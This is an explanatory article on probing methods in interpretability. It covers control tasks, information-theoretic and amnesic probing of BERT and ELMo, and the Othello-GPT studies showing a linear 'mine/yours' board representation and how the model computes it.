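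*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the probe's distances were designed to capture whether two words are linked, but not the type and direction of the link. For instance, they show that "chef" and "was" are connected, but not that "chef" is the subject.

A more serious doubt is that the probe may partly guess the links from what the words mean instead of reading grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* took probes trained on normal text and tested them on grammatical sentences made of invented words. With one type of probe, the average share of links recovered fell by 15.4 percentage points. With another, BERT's advantage over a baseline shrank by 53%. Meaning evidently helped the probes, but the invented words may also have disrupted the network itself, which could explain some of the drop.

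### Random tags for every word

A probe can also score well by memorising the vocabulary. If an activation reveals which word it belongs to, the probe can learn from its training labels that "dog" is a noun, even if the network represents nothing about nouns. Hewitt and Liang measure this with a control task, in which the probe learns to predict random tags assigned to words.

They drew the tags from the 45 parts of speech marked in a collection of newspaper text, keeping each about as common as it was there. A word kept its tag wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always be a preposition. No network can have learned such tags from ordinary text, so accuracy on them should reflect the probe alone. The probe can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data.

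Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

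Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. The most common way to restrain probes was dropout, which switches off random units during training. It left the full-sized probe's selectivity at 4.1.

The two types of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them on its own.

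Simpler probes are not always better, however. In finding the word that each word depends on, the nonlinear probe scored 92.3% and a bilinear one, which multiplies two activations through a matrix of weights, scored 89.0%. The control task gave each word a random rule, which was to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The nonlinear probe scored 93.0% on this task, higher than on real grammar. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the most accurate probe for real dependencies was nonlinear, which suggests that the bilinear probe could not read some of the information about the tree.

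Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained layer, so by accuracy the second layer was barely better than random weights. But the probe's selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained layer. Perhaps words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on grammar there. Hewitt writes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that this only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

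Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Its method, which probes a model through a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags and 19.80 points more on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests pointed to the opposite. A probe can memorise the random labels in a control task only if the activations make words easy to tell apart, so control accuracy also depends on the network.

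### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, worked out the case against restraining the probe. They took the quantity of interest to be the mutual information between the activations R and a tag T,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy is never below it, apart from sampling error. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore underestimates the information R carries about the tag, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a probe found the structure or learned the task, because it can learn the task only from information in R.

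Their next step undermines probing itself. By the data processing inequality, BERT's activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce identical activations, the activations also contain no less, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text, and so do those of any other network that gives different sentences different activations.

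Pimentel and colleagues also criticised the control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that gives each word one tag, whereas in natural language the same word can have different tags. They also saw no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising words, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

They then measured how much multilingual BERT adds to fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with different settings and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText vector reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's activation to 0.23. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, which suggests that parts of speech are a poor test of whether a model uses context. For the type of dependency link, BERT did better in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12%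 of the original uncertainty.

In Turkish, probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech when given fastText vectors and 0.36 bits when given BERT activations. BERT's activations cannot actually contain less information about part of speech, because each one identifies the word, and the word alone determines the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the relationship from limited data. So even 50 attempts with powerful probes partly measured how easy the information was to extract. The researchers accept that ease of extraction is worth studying and ask for a precise definition of it. It matters for understanding a network because each later layer can do only a limited amount of computation, and so may be unable to use information that is in the activation but hard to extract.

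### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed such a definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three for 1/8. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

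One way to count it is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first 0.1% without any help. She and Bob each fit the same probe to those labels and use it to encode the next block, then refit on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t labels in the first block, the total is

L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yⱼ | hⱼ),

where the sum covers the remaining labels and each p comes from a probe fitted to the earlier blocks. A pattern that a probe can pick up from a few examples gives a short code. Voita and Titov also tried sending the probe's weights explicitly, with a fitting method that removes unneeded units, and got similar results.

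They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a nonlinear probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but sending the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. On the first layer above the embeddings, the random tags took 515,000 bits and the real ones took 96,000. When they fitted the probe to that layer with a method that could remove units, its two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

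The measure also separates trained networks from untrained ones. In another experiment, probes identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 95.7% from a version with random weights above the trained embeddings. The accuracies differed by only 2.1 percentage points, but the code for the untrained version was about 50% longer.

Voita and Titov found a shorter code for ELMo's first layer than for its second, whereas Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity on the second. These results are compatible because easily identified words help a probe learn real tags quickly, which shortens the code, but also help it memorise random tags, which lowers selectivity.

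*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to take word identity into account directly. It compares two probes. One receives a baseline, such as the word's embedding, with zeros in place of the activation. The other receives the baseline and the activation together. The activation's contribution is

H(label | baseline) − H(label | baseline, activation),

where each H is the lowest cross-entropy that the chosen kind of probe can reach.

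Suppose a probe reaches 90% accuracy with the embedding alone and 90% with the activation alone. If the network dropped some information about the word and added some about its context, a probe given both might reach 97%. Subtracting one 90% score from the other would give zero, even though the activation added information. Because the formula limits the probes to a chosen kind, it measures the information those probes can use, which can increase from one layer to the next even though the total information can't.

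### Erasing a property

A network may not use a property even when a probe can easily extract it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT used a property by removing it from the model's activations and checking whether the model still predicted the right words.

They removed it by repeated projection. First they fitted a linear classifier to predict the property. For each of its weight vectors w, the projection takes away the part of the activation that lies along w:

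h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

With h = (2, 1) and w = (1.5, −1), h′ is about (1.08, 1.62) and w·h′ is 0, so this classifier can no longer predict the property from h′. But another direction may still predict it. Elazar and colleagues therefore fitted a new classifier to the projected activations, projected again, and repeated both steps until the classifier was at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

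Removing hundreds of directions could damage any model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results at BERT's last layer, just before it predicts words. The words were visible in the input, and before any removal BERT named about 94% of them correctly. All columns except the number of directions are in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
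|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Kind of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is strong. Removing the 12-tag version of this information lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, the same removal cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

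The result for dependency links is much weaker, since the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions and removing dimensions at random did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the damaged model and retrained its word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency links, so the procedure had removed other information too.

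A probe could read phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the baseline, yet removing them made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions (0.085). Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

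*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the repeated projection with these two more precise methods in three cases. In two of them, removing random directions did more harm than the repeated projection, so those results gave no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with the newer methods.

Mean projection, the simpler of the two, removes only the directions in which the average activations of the classes differ. For 41 types of dependency link, that is at most 40 directions instead of 738. Once all the classes have the same average, no linear probe can reach a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant guess, because the loss is convex.

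### Why a decodable property may go unused

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the end. Their experiments with hidden words support this, since removing the boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, 5 to 7 of 12. The information is likely to remain after that, because what a transformer layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe on the last layer can therefore read information that the network no longer uses.

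A probe may also decode a property only because that property correlates with something else. For instance, a word's grammatical role correlates with its position in the sentence, so a probe for the role can rely partly on position.

The layer where a probe scores best is not necessarily the layer where the property matters most. When words were hidden from the model, removing information about the 12 parts of speech greatly harmed its performance around layer 3, even though probes could read the parts of speech accurately only towards the end of the network.

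A network may still use a property even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The projection removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers largely rebuilt the information from what remained.

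## The Othello board: a failed linear probe and its repair

Nobody can say exactly what a language model must track to predict the next word, but in a board game the position determines which moves are legal, and a short program can work out the position from the moves played so far. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello games and then probed it for the board position. They wanted to know whether a network trained only to continue sequences learns surface statistics (a long list of correlations between moves) or a world model (an internal representation of the state of whatever the sequences describe).

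### The game and the model

Two players play Othello on an 8-by-8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and black moves first. On each move, a player places a disc on an empty square to trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of their own, then turns over all the trapped discs. For example, if black has a disc on B3, white has one on C3 and D3 is empty, black can play D3 and turn the disc on C3 black. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move, after at most 60 moves.

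The list of moves gives only the square of each new disc. The empty squares are the ones missing from the list. Colour is much harder to work out, because a disc can be flipped many times, often by a move several squares away.

Li and colleagues gave the model 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. It has 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. They started from random weights, even for the embeddings, so the model began with no information that B4 and C4 are neighbours. They then trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It never received the rules, a board or the colour of a disc. Because the moves were random, strategy could not help it predict them, and the best it could do was spread its probability over the legal moves.

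On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second model, trained on a much smaller collection of games between human players, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

Memorised games could not explain this performance. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another model without any game that began with one of them, C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate on unseen sequences was still only 0.02%. This result is stronger evidence against memorisation than for a board inside the model, because rules of thumb about which squares become playable after which others might also carry over to new games, and because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

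Other networks have the same ability. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) retrained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the random games in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. All seven produced illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

### Probing for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares. It received the activation at the latest move and chose between "black", "white" and "empty". They tried both a linear probe and a nonlinear one with a single hidden layer, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)). These are the error rates in percent:

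| Probe | Model | After layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | Human games | 24.2 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Linear | Random games | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear | Untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Nonlinear | Human games | 12.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
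| Nonlinear | Random games | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The linear probe's error never fell below 20%, only a few percentage points lower than on an untrained network. The nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%.

The untrained network provides good evidence that the nonlinear probe was not itself working out the board from a record of the moves. That network's activations also contain traces of the moves, yet the nonlinear probe did barely better on them than the linear one. Training had evidently made the board far easier to recover from the activations. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, and that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

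### Editing the board through the nonlinear probe

They then tested whether the model used what the probe read. Gradient descent normally adjusts a probe's weights and leaves the activation h alone. Li and colleagues did the reverse: they kept the probe fixed, chose a board that differed from the real one in a single square, and changed the activation in small steps,

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h.

Here L is the cross-entropy between the probe's prediction from h and the chosen board, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the step until the probe's prediction matched the chosen board.

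Editing the activation after only one layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc, probably because it could still use unedited activations from earlier moves. The most effective intervention therefore edited the activation after every layer from the fourth to the last.

If the model uses the board, its predictions should change to the moves that are legal on the edited board. For instance, turning the white disc on C3 black should rule out D3 for black, unless D3 traps a disc in another direction. For an edited board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's N most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 boards, the model averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

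Every illegal move on such a list takes the place of a legal one, so an imperfect list has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the model's list was perfect for at least 94% of the edited boards.

Another 1,000 boards were positions that cannot arise in legal play. On these, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the model could not have learned which moves usually follow in positions that never occur.

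### From black and white to mine and yours

The edits seemed to support a nonlinear representation, since they were made with a nonlinear probe and worked. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recalls that the question was open. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, thought the model had learned a nonlinear one.

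Nanda examined individual neurons, the units inside a layer, and noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were the other way round. The colours are opposite in the two cases, but in both, D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

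Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore changed the labels. A disc became "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. In practice they went by odd and even moves, which comes to the same thing unless a player has had to pass. They used the model that Li and colleagues had trained on random games, and tested the probes on 1,000 new games. The table gives accuracy in percent, with layers numbered as in their paper:

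| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% and beat the nonlinear probe for colour. The result held up when Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, fitted new probes to the same model using far fewer positions and got 98.6% for the new labels and 74.5% for colour.

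The bottom row of the table is probably one layer ahead of the others. The colour rows begin at about 62%, which is plausible for the embedding of the latest move, but the bottom row begins at 90.9%, which is probably too high for the latest move alone. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model of the same size and report almost the same series for the new labels, from 90.8% after layer 1 to 99.5% after layer 8.

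The papers also differ somewhat on how badly the linear probe for colour did. Li and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 79.6%, while Nanda and colleagues reported 75.0% for the same model. The reason is unclear, but Hazineh and colleagues found at most 75.8% on their own model, so the lower figure looks more typical.

The baselines differ much more. On an untrained network, Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy, compared with 71% to 73% in the earlier paper. Always answering "empty" would do better than 37%, so the earlier baseline is more useful.

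### Why a linear probe cannot read colour

The colour of a disc depends on two facts: whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

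c = m × p.

Suppose the network stores m and p along two directions. A linear probe for colour can combine them only into a score

s = am + bp + d,

and it should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. In the two black cases, m and p are both 1 or both −1, so the scores are a + b + d and −a − b + d, which add up to 2d. In the two white cases, the scores are a − b + d and −a + b + d, which also add up to 2d. To get all four right, the probe would need 2d to be both positive and negative. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, a standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve.

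A linear classifier could still get three of the four cases right, but minimising the cross-entropy does not produce such a classifier if the four cases are equally common. Call c × s the margin, which is positive when the probe gives the correct colour the higher probability. The four margins always add up to zero, whatever a, b and d are. The loss for each case is log(1 + e^(−margin)). This function is convex, so the average loss cannot be lower than the loss at the average margin of zero, which is log 2. Setting a, b and d to zero achieves this minimum and gives each colour a probability of one half.

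Empty squares do not have this problem, because an empty square is empty whoever is to move. The accuracy of a linear probe for colour should therefore depend on how many squares are empty. Li and colleagues appear to give the error rate of always answering "empty" as 52.95% in one place and 47% in another, but counting the squares settles the matter. After t moves, 60 − t squares are empty. Over the first 59 moves of a full-length game, the average is 30 of the 64 squares, or about 47%, so the error rate is about 53%. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc would then score

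0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.73.

The linear probe scored 73.3% on the untrained network after layer 1. Random layers seem to preserve the list of squares played, and a weighted sum of that information is enough to identify the empty squares. The layers seem to add little information about the colour of the discs.

The accuracy of about 75% on trained networks is slightly better than guessing. One likely reason is that the four cases are not equally common. The player who has just moved has added a disc and turned over at least one more, so more of the discs on the board tend to be "yours" than "mine". A probe can use this by favouring "white" whenever black is to move. If 54% of the discs were "yours", this alone would raise the accuracy to nearly 76%. About 75% is still a poor score, since Garg reached 80% from a record of who placed each disc, without turning any over.

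Nanda's first successful probes fit this explanation well. Both were trained on the colour labels, one using only positions with black to move and the other only those with white to move. Within each group p is constant, so colour determines ownership, and each linear probe was almost perfect. The two probes' directions for telling black from white were nearly opposite, so they cancel out when both kinds of position are in one training set.

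The derivation also shows how little a nonlinear probe has to add. Two hidden units are enough:

c = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1.

This equals 1 when m and p are the same and −1 when they differ. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe did something like this. If so, the probe read two things that the model stores linearly and then combined them, a step the model doesn't need to perform.

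This also helps explain why edits through this probe worked. As long as the turn stays the same, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner, so gradient descent could have made much the same change as a push along the ownership direction.

### Editing by adding a vector

If the board is stored along directions, there should be no need for gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues replaced it with one addition at each layer,

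h′ = h + αw,

where w is the linear probe's direction for the new state of the square, such as "mine", and α sets the strength. They repeated the earlier test on 1,000 boards, and also tried erasing a disc by adding the direction for "empty". The table gives the average number of errors per board:

| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
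| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Vector addition worked as well as gradient descent for flipping discs and better for erasing them. The model's list of moves had no errors for at least 99% of the boards with an erased disc.

Vector addition is simpler than gradient descent and also gives better evidence about how the model works. Gradient descent can search 512 dimensions for any change that produces the desired probe output, and it may find one that has little to do with the model's normal operation. With vector addition, the probe fixes the direction in advance, and the experimenter chooses only the strength and the layers. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from unedited layers may remain in the residual stream, or that the model corrects for the edit.

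Both studies compare their edits with no intervention, not with pushes in random directions. This matters less here than in most such experiments, because a random push might well spoil the predictions but is very unlikely to produce all the legal moves for a particular altered board.

Directions should also combine, so that adding the vectors for several squares changes all of those squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* and found almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But they tried many strengths on each board, so their figures probably describe the best case.

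*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also tested whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. It fitted a linear probe for each square after layer 5, with 99.4% accuracy, then removed the two directions that separate the square's three states and fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe scored 33%, which is chance if the three labels count equally. So two directions out of 512 contained everything a linear probe could read about a square.

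### A readable board in a model that cannot use it

Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello models with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, still played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" about as accurately from this model as from the first layer of the deeper models, where accuracy was roughly 91%.

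To test whether the models used this information, the researchers took positions in which a player could choose between two moves. They ran the model on one move, then changed the activation so that the probe's output matched the board that the other move would have produced. If the model relies on the board, its scores for the next move should then resemble those it gives after the other move. The scores shifted this way in the eight-layer model, mainly in the middle layers and early in the game, and in a model with four layers and one attention head, but not in the one-layer model.

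The failure in the one-layer model was partly to be expected. The edit comes after the only layer, so all that remains is the final weighted sum that scores each possible move. A move is legal if there is an opposing disc next to the square and one of the player's own discs beyond it, and no weighted sum can check for that combination. A probe could read the board from the layer's output, but the model had no later layer in which to work out legal moves from it.

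The same thing seems to happen at the end of the eight-layer model. Edits in its last two layers had no effect on the predictions, even though the linear probe was most accurate there. Li and colleagues had similarly noticed that if they edited only the deepest layers, the probe read the new board but the model had too little computation left to use it.

### Choosing the labels

The model has to predict moves for both players, and a legal move for either one traps the opponent's discs between the player's own. Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" lets the model use one set of computations for both players, instead of the two it would need with "black" and "white". People watching a game would naturally label the discs by colour, but Nanda and colleagues warn that assuming the model does the same risks "projecting our preconceptions".

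A failed linear probe is therefore evidence about the particular labels it was trained to predict. The low score for colour was correct, and other researchers have reproduced it. But it was a mistake to infer that the board had no linear representation, because the labels mixed the state of the board with whose turn it was.

But if researchers can change the labels whenever a probe fails, they can make almost anything look linear. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects. If one of its neurons holds the square of the distance, we could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the activations are consistent with both descriptions.

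The new Othello labels had better support than the probe's score. They came from a pattern in the model's neurons instead of a search through possible labels, and they fit the rules of the game. Researchers could then use the probe's directions to predict how the model's moves would change on boards they had made up. Some attention heads attend only to one player's moves, which is evidence about how the model computes the board but also supports the new labels.

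Nanda's separate probes for black's and white's turns also suggest a simple check for other cases. When a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, a researcher can split the data by a variable that might reverse the labels and fit a linear probe to each part. If the new probes succeed and their directions are nearly opposite, the network probably stores the property linearly under a different description. Guessing which variable to split by is the difficult part, and there may be very many candidates outside a board game.

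## How the Othello model computes the board

The directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also help researchers trace how the model works out the board. Because the residual stream is a running total, a linear probe's score splits into one part for each component that has added to it:

w·h = w·(embedding) + w·(output of component 1) + w·(output of component 2) + …

Nanda and colleagues consider this a major reason to care whether a representation is linear, because a nonlinear probe's score can't be divided up this way.

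Each layer of the Othello model has eight attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves to the current one, and 2,048 neurons, which process the result. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream. If the sum is high enough, the neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the stream. Most of the Othello studies number the layers from 0 to 7.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note, traces one square, C4, early in one game. After layer 0, the probe gave "mine" and "yours" about equal probability. After layer 1, it correctly favoured "yours". Along the direction for "C4 is mine", the stream entering layer 1 contributed −0.07, the layer's attention heads contributed 0.19 and its neurons contributed −0.77, so the neurons were responsible for the change. The same method gives the contribution of each neuron.

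### Empty squares

A square stays occupied once a player has filled it, so the model only has to check whether the square appears anywhere in the list of moves. Attention heads can do this in one step.

Nanda and colleagues first showed this from the model's weights, without running it on any games. They multiplied the embedding of a move such as A4 by the matrices of a first-layer head, which gives the vector the head writes when it copies that move to a later position. If the vector means "played", it should point away from the probe's direction for "A4 is empty". The cosine similarity between the two averaged −0.86 over the 60 squares. *From States to Dynamics* puts the typical magnitude for two random directions in 512 dimensions at about 0.035.

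The probe's accuracy fits this account. It separated empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% immediately after them.

Nanda and colleagues also compared 4,569 partial games containing a chosen move with versions in which another legal move replaced it. This confirmed that different heads handle the two players' moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, another working note, found the same division, with three heads copying moves made an odd number of turns ago and two copying moves made an even number of turns ago. The head numbers in the two studies match if one counts from 1 and the other from 0.

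According to the note, each of the 60 squares has one neuron in layer 0 that is active only when a player has just moved there. It is unclear why the model needs these neurons, since the embedding already identifies the latest move. The note suggests that the model may have capacity to spare.

### Discs that have just flipped

Working out who owns a disc is harder. The model has to compute each board from the list of moves. It can't take the previous board and flip the trapped discs, as a person would, because information in a transformer only moves up through the layers. When a late layer has finished the board for one move, the early layers can't use that board at the next move. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the model has eight.

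They were therefore surprised to find a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. They scored this probe with F1, which combines the share of flagged discs that had flipped with the share of flipped discs that the probe flagged. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because most squares don't change on each move. The F1 score rose from 0.75 at the first layer they tested to 0.97 five layers later.

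To test whether the model used this direction, they subtracted it for one disc that had just flipped, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on a board with that disc changed. The predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit. The direction therefore affects the predictions, but editing it left more errors than editing the directions for "mine" and "yours", which left about 0.1.

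### Legal moves before the board

If the model always worked out the board before deriving the legal moves from it, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer where the probes classified all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the model's final output step to each layer to find the first one whose top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

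From about move 30, the model sometimes computed the legal moves before all 64 squares of the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The trend also held under two looser standards, one requiring only 90% of the squares and the other only the squares needed to make each legal move playable.

The model still uses the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. But the model might also use a shortcut at this stage, because few empty squares remain and a larger share of them are legal moves. For example, it could check whether an empty square is surrounded by certain discs. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways to find a legal move, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it with the board.

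So the edits show that the board can determine the predictions, but not that every prediction depends on a complete board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by adapting trained models to new tasks. The models tended to treat different Othello boards as the same when those boards allowed the same set of moves. Models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, recovered the full board poorly, but the boards they produced allowed the right moves. Training a model only to predict legal moves does little to make it track differences between boards that don't affect those moves.

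### The bag of heuristics

In 2024, researchers in a training programme with Nanda argued that the model works out the board by adding up many rules of thumb, which they called a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a single procedure. In their account, each rule covers a small part of the board and is sometimes wrong.

The best example, from the working note on C4, is neuron 421 in layer 1. If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sensible because a disc placed on A4 often traps the discs next to it in that line, which then belong to the player who just moved.

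The note also traces how the model detects these conditions. One neuron in layer 0 is active when A4 is the latest move, and it helps to activate neuron 421. Another is active if nobody has played B4 yet, and it suppresses neuron 421. Three attention heads switch this second neuron off when B4 appears earlier in the game.

A move to A4 may instead trap discs along a different line, so the rule can fail. In 13 of 50 test games, B4 or C4 did not end up as "yours". In six of these, one of the two squares was empty, and neuron 421 correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of them was "mine", and the neuron pushed the model's representation of the board in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the mistake by layer 4 at the latest.

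These failures are the most persuasive evidence, because a procedure that followed the rules of Othello exactly would not repeatedly make the same local mistake and then repair it. Still, the rule accounts for only 20–25% of the change at C4 in the game where the group found it, and the claim that the rest of the board works the same way is a conjecture. The group could not rule out that the model had also learned a compact algorithm.

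They found a similar arrangement in the second half of the computation, where the model uses the board to work out which moves are legal. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about 75% of these patterns, layers 4 to 6 contained a neuron that almost perfectly detected either the pattern alone or a group of patterns, including that one, that allow the same move.

### Finding the rules automatically

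Tracing neurons by hand is slow, so *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 is "mine" or whether the latest move flipped D1. Each path to a high prediction can be read as a rule. In layer 5, the trees achieved an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

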